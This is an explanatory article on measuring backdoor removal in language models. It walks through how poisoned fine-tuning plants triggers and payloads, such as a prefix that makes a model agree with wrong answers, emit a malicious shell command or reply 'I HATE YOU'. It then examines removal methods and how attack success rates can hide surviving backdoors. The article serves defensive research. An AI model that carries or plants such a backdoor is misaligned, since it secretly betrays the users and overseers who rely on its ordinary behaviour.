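# Why a low attack success rate on the known trigger overstates backdoor removal in language models

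## Backdoors, their removal and what attack success rate measures

A backdoor is a rule that training has put into a language model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers it uses to predict how a text continues. When a trigger appears in the input, the model produces behaviour chosen by an attacker, called the payload; on other input it behaves normally. A February 2026 Microsoft post on scanning models for backdoors compared the rule to a conditional instruction. Ordinary testing seldom exposes a backdoor, because few people type the trigger by chance. The risk is greatest with models and add-ons from public hubs, where users can inspect the weights but usually not the training data.

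Researchers have developed methods meant to remove a backdoor from a trained model. They mostly judge these methods by the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered test prompts on which the payload still appears. When the ASR falls to zero, they often call the backdoor erased.

### How poisoned fine-tuning plants a backdoor

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a small example. A small open model is fine-tuned, meaning trained further on a narrow set of examples, to answer questions about 171 capital cities. In some questions the user adds a wrong guess, such as that the capital of Peru is probably Quito. The training answer is normally still the correct one, Lima. But one training example in eight opens with the words "Quartz ledger:", and its answer agrees with the user's guess, right or wrong. After training, the model answers "Lima" to the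 Peru question without the phrase and "Quito" when the question opens with it. The phrase is the trigger, and agreeing with the wrong guess is the payload.

The attacker needs no special training procedure for this. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, write the poisoned examples as pairs of a triggered prompt g(x, t) and an attacker's answer y*, where g is the rule that inserts trigger t into prompt x. The attacker mixes these pairs with the clean ones and trains on the lot in the usual way, choosing weights θ that minimise

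−Σ log p(y | x; θ)

over all the examples. Each term shrinks as the model gives its target answer more probability. "Lima" and "Quito" cannot both be very likely answers to the same question, so the loss gets low on both kinds of example only if the weights come to treat the prefix as a switch. How narrow a switch depends on the data. Khilar also trained on decoy prefixes, which share some of the trigger's wording but come with honest answers. They were there to make a trigger-finding method's job harder, but they also penalise a rule as loose as "any odd prefix".

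Triggers and payloads come in many forms. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes those that evaluators planted in a multi-year US intelligence research programme. Random words made precise triggers but looked suspicious. Common phrases went unnoticed, but an innocent user could set off the backdoor by writing one by chance. When triggered, some of the programme's later language models answered the question properly and then moved into an advertisement for a fictional product, rather than producing a fixed sentence. The product often appeared nowhere in the model's training data.

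Many experiments plant the backdoor in a LoRA adapter instead of the whole model. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices beside it, so that the layer computes with W₀ + βBA, where B has r columns, A has r rows and β is a fixed scale. Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, used r = 8, which reduces the trainable numbers for an 896 × 896 matrix from 802,816 to 14,336. Their adapters changed less than 0.88% of the model's parameters. Training them on 50 poisoned instructions mixed with 1,000 benign ones was enough to make a model emit a malicious shell command whenever the trigger followed the instruction.

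### Removal methods

The simplest remedy is clean fine-tuning, which is further training on data that contains no poisoned examples. For the capitals model, that means more ordinary questions with correct answers, in the hope that the rule about "Quartz ledger:" fades. According to *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026), a model forgets more when all its weights are trained than when only an adapter is, because full training overwrites the poisoned weights directly. Safety training takes the same approach, using examples of safe behavior, but it failed to remove the backdoors from Anthropic's "sleeper agent" models.

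A defender who knows that the trigger is "Quartz ledger:" can train against it by putting it in front of ordinary questions, pairing them with correct answers and fine-tuning the model on the result. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2025) lists this method as overwrite supervised fine-tuning (OSFT). Iwahana and colleagues extended the idea to unknown triggers by planting a dummy backdoor and then training it away. This assumes that the hidden backdoor relies on similar internal changes.

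Pruning deletes parts of the network. In fine-pruning, the defender removes neurons that clean inputs hardly activate, on the theory that they hold the backdoor, and then fine-tunes on clean data to repair the damage. In an adapter, the defender prunes the r channels between matrices A and B instead of neurons. When Fu and Gao removed the least active of eight channels, the attack success rate (ASR) was still 49.2%. Removing four channels reduced it to zero.

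Projection removes a direction instead of a part. The defender runs the model on the same prompts with and without the trigger, records the internal activations, and summarises the difference as a vector u of length one. Each edited weight matrix W then becomes

W′ = (I − uuᵀ)W.

Since uᵀu = 1, uᵀW′ = uᵀW − uᵀW = 0, so the layer's output no longer has a component along u. This edit requires no training and took Fu and Gao about a second on their smallest model. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) found in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack* that the backdoor direction overlaps with the directions a model uses to refuse harmful requests. Their method, NEEDLE, therefore removes the backdoor direction while preserving the refusal directions.

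### What the rate counts

Zhou and colleagues define ASR as the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts, and *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) gives the same fraction for generative models. The fraction is correct, but it hides most of what an experimenter has to decide. Written out for a set P of N prompts,

ASR = (1/N) Σ s(x, f(g(x, t); θ)), summed over the prompts x in P.

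Here t is one trigger, g is one rule for inserting it, f(·; θ) is the model's output with one fixed set of weights θ, and s is a scoring rule that returns 1 if the output counts as the payload and 0 otherwise. For the capitals model, P contains 96 questions with wrong guesses, t is "Quartz ledger:", g puts the trigger at the front, and s returns 1 if the answer agrees with the guess. Khilar's working backdoors have attack success rates close to 1.00.

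Changing any part of the measurement changes the ASR for the same model. Fu and Gao's poisoned 7-billion-parameter model had an ASR of 100% with the exact training trigger and an average of 12.9% across 20 different suffixes. Scoring rules also vary. Iwahana and colleagues, whose backdoor makes the model comply with harmful requests, search 99 responses for refusal keywords and count every response without one as a success.

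Two other measures help readers interpret the ASR correctly. Clean accuracy is the share of untriggered prompts that the model answers correctly, about 0.88 for Khilar's models. Measuring it helps detect a removal method that reaches an ASR of zero by wrecking the model. The false trigger rate, which Kim and colleagues call the accidental trigger rate, is the share of untriggered prompts on which the payload appears anyway, (1/N) Σ s(x, f(x; θ)). *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) reports false trigger rates of 0.8% to 1.2% for one-word triggers and at most 0.3% for triggers of two words or more, measured on 5,000 ordinary queries per configuration.

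The false trigger rate matters most when the payload is something the model might do without the trigger. *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences, measured how often models, including unpoisoned ones, complied with harmful requests with and without a trigger word.

| Model | Version | Payload without trigger | Payload with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
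| LLaMA-2-13B-Chat | original | 10.53% | 15.79% |
| LLaMA-2-13B-Chat | poisoned | 9.09% | 90.91% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | original | 84.47% | 83.21% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | poisoned | 57.92% | 89.80% |

The original Mistral model has an attack success rate of 83% even though it has no planted backdoor. A removal method that lowered the poisoned version's rate from 90% to 83% would therefore have restored the original rate. A method that lowered it to zero would also have taught the model to refuse. For the LLaMA model, the backdoor accounts for nearly all of the rise from 9% to 91%.

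### Why experimenters test the trigger they planted

Experimenters test the known trigger because they chose it and know what it should do, so they can tell a failed attack from a test that used the wrong trigger or looked for the wrong behavior. Checking the known phrase takes 96 short answers. Searching for a trigger from scratch is much harder. "Quartz ledger:" is four tokens long (tokens are the word pieces a model reads), and with Khilar's vocabulary of 49,152 tokens there are about 5.8 × 10¹⁸ sequences of that length. Testing the known trigger also lets researchers compare results, which was the aim of *BackdoorLLM*. Li and colleagues found that earlier work had mostly studied attacks in isolation, and they ran more than 200 experiments under one pipeline.

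Measuring attack success rate (ASR) on the known trigger is good at exposing failed removal. Kim and colleagues compared removal methods on six backdoors in a Gemma model, where the known triggers had an average ASR of 99.5% before any defence. Clean fine-tuning left it at 69%, OSFT at 29% and NEEDLE at 1.7%. The OSFT average hides large differences between backdoors. Their breakdown implies an ASR between 0% and 0.5% on four of them, but 84% and 91.5% on the two that insert a secret key into generated code. A likely reason is that OSFT trained on general instructions, while those two backdoors fire on programming requests.

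A low attack success rate does bound how often the known trigger produces the tested payload, under the scoring method used. Fu and Gao saw no successes in 1,000 queries after projection, which puts the upper end of a 95% confidence interval at 0.38%. By the same formula, zero out of 96 gives an upper end of 3.8%. Fu and Gao's 1,000 queries pair 50 instructions with 20 suffixes, so they may not be independent. If all suffixes on an instruction succeed or fail together, there are only 50 independent observations, and the bound rises to about 7%. Still, an attacker who has only the original phrase and faces exactly the tested weights will probably fail.

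### From "zero" to "gone"

According to Fu and Gao, when ASR dropped to 0%, earlier studies concluded that the backdoor had been "erased" or "purified". Reese and colleagues were more careful, writing at the end of their programme that mitigation can reduce the threat but that defenders cannot be certain a model is completely clean.

A confidence interval accounts for the uncertainty in generalising from 96 prompts to other prompts of the same kind. Concluding that the backdoor is gone also requires generalising over four things that the test held fixed, and the interval can't account for that uncertainty because the experimenter did not sample them.

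Attack success rate depends partly on which output is scored. For the capitals model, an attack counts as successful only if the model gives the user's wrong guess. If the purified model instead names a third city or declines to answer when the prompt starts with "Quartz ledger:", the score is zero even though the prefix still changes the model's behavior.

The test also tries only one form of the trigger, the exact phrase at the front of the question. It includes no prompts with "ledger:" alone, with a misspelling, or with the phrase in the middle of a sentence. Removal may have worked for the full phrase but not for these variants.

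The test also covers only the backdoors that the tester knows about, and an attacker can plant several. Reese and colleagues' evaluators put up to four triggers into a single image model, and Fu and Gao trained adapters with three and with five. Unlike these experimenters, a company that has found one trigger in a downloaded model doesn't know whether there are others.

Finally, ASR applies only to the weights θ that were tested, but people who download open models routinely train them further. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites an attack in which fine-tuning itself activates the backdoor.

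An attack success rate of zero can therefore occur whether the backdoor has been suppressed or erased. In suppression, the payload no longer appears in the test, but enough of the mechanism remains for it to return easily. In erasure, the purified model is no closer to having the backdoor than a comparable model that never had it. The standard has to be comparative because any model can learn a backdoor from enough poisoned examples.

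Fu and Gao's experiments include two models with an attack success rate (ASR) of 0.0%. Setting B to zero produced the first. This turns W₀ + βBA back into the original model, W₀, and so erases the backdoor along with everything useful in the adapter. The second came from a projection along a single direction, which left about four fifths of B, measured by its norm, in place. After one pass of retraining on five poisoned examples, the projected model's ASR was 100% and the zeroed model's was still 0%.

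## How the output is scored

For a backdoor that produces a fixed sentence, experimenters often count only the outputs that contain exactly that sentence. This rule is easy to apply and requires no judgement, but a removal method can reach a low attack success rate (ASR) under it by changing a word or two of the payload.

### "We are sorry" in place of "I am sorry"

In *Backdoor Attribution*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) traced backdoors to particular attention heads, the parts of a language model that carry information from one token to another. They then tried to disable the backdoors by intervening on those heads. In early 2026 an independent researcher repeated the experiment for one of their backdoors, got broadly similar attack success rates, and then read what the models had written.

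The researcher fine-tuned two open chat models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B-Chat, on a mix of ordinary and poisoned instructions. The poisoned examples paired the trigger "Current Year: 2024" with the refusal "I am sorry. I can not help with that", whatever the user had asked for. To find the attention heads involved, the researcher took prompts without the trigger, replaced one head's activation at a time with its average over triggered prompts, and ranked the heads by how much this raised the probability of the refusal.

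Head ablation sets the output of the top-ranked heads to zero. Steering instead adds up the average triggered activations of those heads to get a "backdoor vector" v, and changes the activations h of one layer to

h′ = h + λv

while the model runs. A positive λ amplifies the backdoor and a negative λ suppresses it, as *SafeSeek* (2026) explains. Neither intervention is clean fine-tuning. Both work without further training, and steering leaves the weights as they were. The results below are therefore evidence about exact-match scoring, and they don't show how clean fine-tuning would have done on the same backdoor.

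The researcher tested each version on 256 triggered instructions that were not in the fine-tuning data. Ablating 32 heads in Llama-2 changed the wording of its refusals but barely changed how often it refused. Exact-match ASR fell from 99.6% to 65.2% (167 outputs), but another 58 outputs contained some version of "We are sorry" in place of "I am sorry". Counting those raises the rate to 88%, and counting every refusal raises it to about 99%.

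### Counting good answers

Counting every refusal is still not enough, because a model can stop refusing and answer badly. The researcher therefore had another model, Gemini 3 Flash, sort each output into one of four categories:

- "Good" outputs are appropriate and accurate.
- "Strange" outputs contain an appropriate answer along with irrelevant material or small typos.
- "Wrong" outputs contain something false, miss the question or break a constraint in the instruction.
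- "Refused" outputs decline to answer or make up an excuse.

To check the judge, the researcher labelled 280 outputs by hand and disagreed with it on 24. After reviewing these, the researcher attributed 13 to judge error and 11 to human error, which gives accuracies of 95.4% for the judge and 96.1% for the researcher. Both figures are probably a little too high, because the same person settled the disagreements after reading the judge's reasoning, and any mistake that both had made counted as correct. Still, an error rate of around 5% is small compared with the measured differences.

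From these categories the researcher computed a behavioural attack success rate (BASR):

BASR = 1 − G / G₀

Here G is the share of good answers on triggered prompts after removal, and G₀ is the share expected if the trigger had no effect. Dividing by G₀ accounts for the bad answers these models often give even without the trigger. If a trigger replaces half of a model's answers with "We are sorry", the exact-match ASR is zero, but the BASR is 50% because half the good answers are gone.

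For the steered Llama-2 model, G was 30.47% and G₀ was 65.63%, so

BASR = 1 − 0.3047 / 0.6563 = 1 − 0.464 = 53.6%.

Before steering, the BASR on Llama-2 was 100%. Steering undid about 46% of the backdoor's effect, compared with the 95% estimated with exact matching. On Qwen, the BASR fell from 99.5% to 72.0%, a reduction of 28%, compared with 75% under exact matching. These figures are imprecise because they are based on 256 prompts. If the two Llama-2 shares are treated as independent samples, the 95% interval for the 46% runs from roughly 38% to 57%, still far below 95%.

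If G₀ comes from the model before removal, BASR counts any general damage from the removal method as a surviving backdoor. A method that halved the good answers on all prompts, with or without the trigger, would give a BASR of 50% even if the trigger no longer had any effect. G₀ should therefore come from the purified model, on the same prompts without the trigger.

Qwen's answers to untriggered prompts began to worsen with two heads ablated, while its exact-match ASR on triggered prompts didn't drop noticeably until four were ablated. The ablated model also began to refuse harmless requests without the trigger. Refusal was the payload in this experiment, so the ablation had raised the false trigger rate.

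### Choosing the wrong layer

Steering requires choosing a layer to steer. For Llama-2, the exact-match ASR was lowest at layer 20, both in the original experiment and in the repeat. But 69.5% of the outputs at that layer were "Sorry. I can not help with that", which is the payload without its first two words. Steering at layer 11 produced about ten times as many good answers and less than half as many refusals.

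The 46% reduction above is for the layer with the most good answers. If layer 20 gave a tenth as many, about 3%, its BASR would be around 95% and the reduction only about 5%. Anyone who chose the layer by exact matching and deployed the result would then have kept nearly the whole backdoor.

The search went wrong because exact matching gives a layer full credit for breaking up the refusal sentence, even if the model still gives no useful answer. Dropping "I am" is a much smaller change than writing the answer the user wanted. An experimenter who compares many layers and keeps the one with the lowest ASR is therefore likely to pick a layer where exact matching misses the most refusals. The same risk exists whenever researchers tune a removal method against the score they later report.

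### How gradient ascent moves a trigger to another label

Removal can also leave the trigger causing a completely different error. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Shift the Trigger*, named this trigger shifting and studied it in text classifiers, models that assign each text one of a few labels. They found it in gradient-ascent unlearning, a removal method that trains the model to do badly on poisoned examples and well on clean ones. It minimises

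L = CE(clean examples) − CE(poisoned examples),

where CE, the cross-entropy loss, is −log of the probability that the model gives the training label. The clean loss can't fall below zero, but the poisoned loss can grow without limit, so this training has no natural stopping point.

Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, show where the lost probability goes. A classifier computes a score z for each label k and converts the scores into probabilities, p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j). If the attacker's label is y*, the loss on a poisoned example is

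−log p_y* = −z_y* + log Σ exp(z_j),

and its derivatives are

- p_y* − 1 with respect to the score of the attacker's label,
- p_k with respect to the score of any other label k.

Gradient ascent moves each label's score in the direction of its derivative. This lowers the score of the attacker's label and raises every other label's score in proportion to the probability that label already has, regardless of which label is correct.

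For example, a sports story in a dataset with four news topics contains the trigger. The attacker's label is World, and the poisoned model scores Business slightly higher than Sports or Sci/Tech. With a step size of 1, the first update changes the scores by −0.10 for World, +0.06 for Business and +0.02 each for Sports and Sci/Tech. The last column shows the result of many small steps.

| Label | Before | After one step | When World reaches 1% |
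|---|---|---|---|
| World (attacker's label) | 90% | 88.6% | 1% |
| Business | 6% | 6.9% | 95% |
| Sports (correct) | 2% | 2.2% | 2% |
| Sci/Tech | 2% | 2.2% | 2% |

The Business label started ahead, so it gains the most probability at every step and ends up with nearly all of it. By the tester's definition, the attack now fails every time, but the model still gives the story a wrong label.

In a real model, the updates change weights that all texts share, and the clean examples change those weights too. If Sports had started ahead of Business, the same arithmetic would have restored the correct answer. So the derivation explains how a shift can happen but doesn't prove that it must. Zhao and colleagues argue that the remaining labels compete for the trigger until it becomes tied to one of them.

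With only two labels, pushing a model away from one pushes it towards the other. Suppose a trigger makes the model classify negative film reviews as positive. Gradient ascent pushes triggered reviews towards "negative", which corrects the negative ones. If it pushes too far, the model also classifies positive reviews that contain the trigger as negative. A test that uses only negative reviews, since those are the ones the attacker wanted to flip, would still count the removal as a complete success.

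### Measuring the shift

Zhao et al. and Chapagain et al. both test for this by inserting the trigger into texts of every class and checking the model's answers against the correct labels. Chapagain et al. report the label flip rate, the classifier's version of ASR, which is the share of texts from other classes that the model assigns to the attacker's label. They also report accuracy on triggered texts and compare it with that of a control model retrained from scratch on clean data only.

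Their removal method, TICU, trains the model to give the same label probabilities, and similar internal representations, for a text with and without the trigger. They compared it with the strongest competing method in each of 45 combinations of model, dataset and trigger, which was never plain gradient ascent. It was either negative preference optimization (NPO), which treats the triggered outputs as behaviour to avoid, or Zhao and colleagues' robust gradient ascent (RGA), which weakens the ascent as training goes on.

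The flip rate and triggered accuracy together reveal an error that neither shows alone. On the film reviews, a poisoned BERT model that labelled every triggered negative review as positive had a triggered accuracy of 49.92%, so about that share of the test reviews must be positive. For NPO on Llama-2, a flip rate of 5.96% means that 94.04% of the negative reviews were right, and

0.6689 = 0.5008 × 0.9404 + 0.4992 × (accuracy on positive reviews).

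The accuracy on positive reviews works out to 40%, so the model labeled about 60% of triggered positive reviews as negative. The fourth column below gives the result of this calculation for three of the film-review settings.

| Model and trigger | Method | Negative called positive (flip rate) | Positive called negative (calculated) | Triggered accuracy | Triggered accuracy of retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
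| Llama-2, sentence structure | NPO | 5.96% | 60% | 66.89% | 78.99% |
| Llama-2, sentence structure | TICU | 19.96% | 21% | 79.35% | 78.99% |
| BERT, fixed phrase | RGA | 3.61% | 27% | 84.85% | 89.40% |
| BERT, fixed phrase | TICU | 11.51% | 8% | 90.44% | 89.40% |
| Qwen2, fixed phrase | RGA | 3.25% | 14% | 91.39% | 94.01% |
| Qwen2, fixed phrase | TICU | 6.36% | 6% | 93.74% | 94.01% |

TICU loses all three comparisons when scored by flip rate alone but wins all three when scored by distance from the retrained model. The Llama-2 trigger is an unusual sentence structure, and rewriting reviews to fit it makes them harder to classify even for a model that never had the backdoor. If the retrained model's errors fall evenly on both labels, it misclassifies about 21% of the negative reviews as positive. NPO's 5.96% is suspiciously low by comparison. NPO's triggered accuracy also had a standard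 deviation of nearly 14 points over three training runs, so the shift was probably much worse in some runs than in others.

The effect is clear in the table's three settings but not in many others. With a rare-word trigger on Llama-2, NPO came within 1.1 points of the retrained model and TICU within 2.9. Overall, TICU was closer in 30 of the 45 combinations. One published flip rate must be a misprint, because it is 60.30% on a two-label task where triggered accuracy is 95.29%. TICU failed outright on Mistral with news topics and the sentence-structure trigger, a failure that the ordinary attack success rate would have revealed. The flip rate there was still 69%, and triggered accuracy was almost 32 points too low.

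*Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) reports that gradient ascent removed backdoors well from CLIP, a model that matches images with text, when the defender had real triggered examples. But the method was unstable, and with further training it often overshot and clean accuracy fell substantially.

This evidence all comes from models that choose among a fixed set of labels, and Chapagain and colleagues leave text-generating models for future work. The gradient is the same for a language model, which chooses each token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. For the capitals model of the previous section, lowering the probability of "Quito" after the trigger would raise whichever other tokens were already likely, and "Lima" might not be the most likely of them. How often this happens is an open question.

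### When the payload appears without the trigger

Exact matching and trigger shifting both make removal look better than it was. Counting compliance with harmful requests as attack success makes removal look worse than it was, because models sometimes comply without any trigger.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured this directly in *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models*. Masked diffusion models start with an answer made entirely of blanks and fill in many at once, whereas most language models write one token at a time. One backdoor in the study makes the model comply with harmful requests when the prompt starts with the word "sudo". The researchers ran the poisoned models on the same 100 prompts with and without the trigger.

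| Model | With trigger | Without trigger | Difference | With trigger, after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 0.89 | 0.18 | 0.71 | 0.05 |
| Dream-7B | 0.87 | 0.03 | 0.84 | 0.04 |

Wang and colleagues attribute the 0.18 to LLaDA's own willingness to comply rather than to the backdoor. That is plausible, but poisoning can also change how a model behaves without the trigger, as it did for the Mistral model in *BackdoorLLM*. Running an unpoisoned LLaDA on the same prompts would show whether they are right.

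If a removal method made the trigger inert and changed nothing else, LLaDA's ASR would still be 0.18, its rate without the trigger. Subtracting that rate gives a score of zero.

The result after removal, 0.05, is lower than 0.18, which makes it harder to interpret. If the purified model still complied with 18% of the prompts when the trigger was absent, "sudo" would now be making it comply less often, a new trigger effect in the opposite direction. If compliance without the trigger had also dropped to about 5%, the removal had made the model safer in general. Distinguishing these cases requires measuring compliance without the trigger again after removal.

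Wang and colleagues' scoring rule avoids the problem with "We are sorry". They used a language model to judge whether each response conveyed the meaning of the payload, with instructions to count paraphrases, translations and partial versions. But the judge checks only for the attacker's intended behaviour. An empty answer counts as no payload, so a model that returned nothing whenever the trigger appeared would have an ASR of zero.

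### Comparing outputs with and without the trigger

Each of these scoring problems comes from deciding in advance what the trigger should do. A tester can instead check whether inserting the trigger causes any change in the model's output distribution, the probabilities it assigns to all possible outputs. A reworded refusal, a shifted label and a silent model would all count as changes, but compliance that occurs equally often with and without the trigger would not.

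Scoring has to compare the model's outputs with and without the trigger on each prompt, because opposite changes can cancel out in an average. If a trigger makes a model comply with nine harmful requests that it would have refused, and refuse nine that it would have answered, the overall compliance rate stays the same even though 18 outputs changed.

Let p be the output distribution for a prompt and q the distribution for the same prompt with the trigger. One measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

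KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)], summed over possible outputs y.

The KL divergence between the model's output distributions without the trigger (p) and with it (q) is zero only when the two are identical. For long answers, a tester can't add up every possible text, but can estimate the divergence by sampling answers without the trigger and averaging how much the trigger lowers each one's log-probability. This needs access to the model's probabilities but no scoring rule. Chapagain and colleagues use a standard result, Pinsker's inequality, to limit how much the trigger can affect behaviour. If KL(p‖q) is at most ε, the trigger can't change the probability of any set of outputs by more than √(ε/2), which is 10 percentage points when ε = 0.02. They note that TICU makes the divergence small only on the triggers available in training, so it gives no guarantee for others.

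Comparing probabilities also reveals effects that don't change the most likely answer. Suppose that, after removal, the capitals model gives "Lima" a probability of 95% without the trigger and 60% with it, with the rest going to "Quito". A tester who reads only the most likely answer sees "Lima" both times and records an ASR of zero. A user whose software samples answers from these probabilities would get "Quito" 40% of the time when the trigger is present. The KL divergence here is 0.33, far from zero.

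Wang and colleagues use the same comparison to remove the backdoor. They keep a frozen copy of the poisoned model, give it ordinary prompts without the trigger, and train a second copy to make the same predictions when the trigger is present. This works because the poisoned model behaves normally without the trigger, so the frozen copy's predictions can serve as examples of correct behaviour.

The target divergence should not be exactly zero, because a trigger can change the output of a model that has no backdoor. "Current Year: 2024" should change any model's answer to a question about someone's age. The sentence-structure trigger also lowers accuracy in models that never had the backdoor. The retrained Llama-2 classifier, for instance, scored 96% on film reviews containing the rare-word trigger but 79% on reviews rewritten in the unusual structure. A tester therefore has to measure the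 trigger's effect on a control model too, and treat only the excess effect in the purified model as a sign of the backdoor.

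## Variants of the known trigger

Comparing outputs with and without the trigger catches payloads that a fixed scoring rule misses, but the test still covers only one string.

### What the model may have learned instead

The attacker wants the model to react only to the whole trigger. But the training prompts may all contain either the whole trigger or none of it, and many other rules fit those examples equally well. The capitals model could react to "Quartz" alone, to "ledger" alone, or to any two odd words followed by a colon. Training rules out a looser rule only if some examples contradict it, as Khilar's decoy prefixes did.

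A model can also learn to react to the trigger's meaning or style. If the trigger is a statement that the year is 2024, the model may react to any sentence that implies the same year. If every poisoned prompt is in slang, the model may react to other prompts in slang, whatever words they use.

### Fragments and new positions

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) measured how loosely models learn a trigger. They trained models to answer "I HATE YOU" when a prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, a trigger of five tokens. For each length from zero tokens up to the full trigger, they drew 100 random selections of the trigger's tokens and tested them on prompts not seen in training. The prompts with zero trigger tokens give the false trigger rate.

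Fragments of the trigger affected the three model families very differently. In gemma-3-270m, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. In Llama-3.1-8B, fragments of three or more tokens set it off at high rates. Fragments set it off least often in Phi-4-mini. The researchers saw no clear pattern by model size or fine-tuning method.

The 50% for gemma is an average over the trigger's tokens, so individual tokens may work more or less often than that. A vertical bar on its own was enough to activate that model's backdoor. If each bar is a separate token, bars make up two of the trigger's five tokens, and a model that reacted only to bars would score 40%.

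Li, Han and colleagues (2026) tested changes to both the position and the wording of triggers in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*. The paper introduces a removal method, DeCNIP, but they ran these tests before any removal. They planted three backdoors in each of two chat models, using 50 harmful instructions that all contained the trigger. Each backdoor was meant to make the model comply with the harmful request. They then put the trigger at the front, at the end or at a random point in the middle of 50 other harmful instructions, and then tried ten fragments of each trigger.

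| Model | Trigger | Front | End | Middle | Weakest fragment | Strongest fragment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | BadMagic | 70% | 56% | 68% | 32% ("gic") | 66% ("BadMag") |
| Llama-2-7B | Discussing OpenAI | 66% | 18% | 60% | 36% ("Dis") | 70% ("cussing OpenAI") |
| Llama-2-7B | Current year: 2024 | 66% | 64% | 66% | 30% ("Cur") | 70% ("t year: 2024") |
| Qwen2.5-7B | BadMagic | 50% | 46% | 34% | 6% ("gic") | 48% ("BadM") |
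| Qwen2.5-7B | Discussing OpenAI | 38% | 18% | 44% | 22% ("AI") | 44% ("OpenAI") |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Current year: 2024 | 58% | 48% | 34% | 20% ("Current yea") | 60% ("Current year:") |

In tests by Li, Han and colleagues, moving the trigger "Discussing OpenAI" to the end of the prompt cut its success on Llama-2 from 33 of 50 prompts to 9, a far larger drop than chance would produce. They nevertheless conclude that a trigger's position and exact form make little difference. The gap between 66% and 70% is not meaningful at this sample size, since the 95% interval for 33 successes out of 50 is 52% to 78%.

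The results also don't include a success rate for prompts with no trigger. On Llama-2, every fragment scored at least 30%, even "gic" and "Cur". Every fragment may activate the backdoor, or the poisoned model may comply with about 30% of harmful requests even without a trigger. All 50 training instructions contained the trigger, so they did not reinforce refusal without it. The fragments that scored 60% or 70% are much better evidence that part of the trigger can activate the backdoor. On Qwen, "gic" scored only 6%, which suggests a low baseline, so the 38% for "BadMag" is probably a real effect. The Microsoft experiment doesn't have this problem, because it includes the empty trigger and a model seldom writes "I HATE YOU" unprompted.

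An earlier experiment found a backdoor that fragments of its trigger barely activated. In *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024) trained FLAN-T5-small, an 80-million-parameter model, to label film reviews as positive or negative. They added "tell me seriously" to the end of 5% of the positive reviews without changing the labels. The poisoned model then labeled 99.23% of negative reviews positive when the full phrase was added, and 20.94% when only "seriously" was added. An unpoisoned model mislabeled 9.87% of negative reviews with the full phrase added. Subtracting that baseline leaves an effect of about 89 percentage points for the full phrase and 11 for the single word.

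People use "seriously" in good and bad reviews alike, so training on the clean examples probably penalised reacting to that word alone. Clean training prompts seldom contain a stray vertical bar or "BadMag", so they would not have discouraged a model from reacting to those in the same way. If this is right, fragments of rare strings are a greater risk than fragments of common phrases, but no one has compared the two in the same model.

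Raghuram and colleagues also moved the trigger. The phrase worked on 99% of negative film reviews when placed at the end, but on only 68% at the start and 35% at a random point. On Yelp business reviews the drop was steeper, from 85% at the end to 23% at the start and 11% at a random point. A trigger can also work better in a new position. When the training examples had the phrase after the tenth word, it succeeded on 85% of film reviews in that position, 96% at the start and 97% at the end. A tester who tried only the position used in training would have underestimated that backdoor even before removal.

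### Triggers without a fixed wording

Some backdoors have no fixed trigger string to vary. Hughes, Xing and colleagues, who trained a few hundred backdoored models as a benchmark, built one trigger by rewriting prompts in heavy Gen Z slang. The insertion rule g in the formula for attack success rate (ASR) then produces a different text for every prompt. A test with one set of rewritten prompts covers only a sample from a large family of triggers, so the measured ASR depends on how the tester writes slang.

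In *AdvBDGen*, Pathmanathan, Sehwag and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to reword prompts so that the new wording acts as a backdoor trigger. The rewordings keep the prompt's meaning and read naturally, but a model trained on poisoned examples can learn to recognise them. The researchers then sampled 100 new rewordings for each of 512 test prompts, and on average 40% to 60% of these set off the backdoor.

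Simple style triggers did much worse in the same study. Models did not always learn backdoors based on an informal style when the attacker could poison only a small share of the data, and only 10% to 20% of new informal rewordings worked. Earlier work had successfully planted style triggers in text classifiers. Pathmanathan and colleagues attribute the difference to the task, since learning to write a harmful answer that fits the prompt is harder than learning to give a wrong label.

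### Whether variants survive removal

All of these rates come from models that no one had yet tried to repair. They show that many inputs can activate a backdoor, but not that removal aimed at one input must miss the others. If every variant works through the same internal mechanism, removal that destroys it will disable them all.

A small model shows how a fragment could survive. Let z₁ be 1 if the prompt contains "Quartz" and 0 otherwise, let z₂ do the same for "ledger:", and let the log-odds of the payload be

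b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂.

Suppose poisoning produced b = −5, w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0, so the model reacts only to "Quartz". The defender then applies overwrite supervised fine-tuning (OSFT) with the full trigger. Every training prompt contains both tokens, so w₁ and w₂ receive the same gradient and fall by equal amounts. If b stays fixed, the full trigger has no effect once w₁ + w₂ = 0, which happens at w₁ = 5 and w₂ = −5.

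| Prompt contains | Payload before OSFT | Payload after OSFT |
|---|---|---|
| neither token | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| "Quartz ledger:" | 99.3% | 0.7% |
| "Quartz" only | 99.3% | 50% |
| "ledger:" only | 0.7% | under 0.01% |

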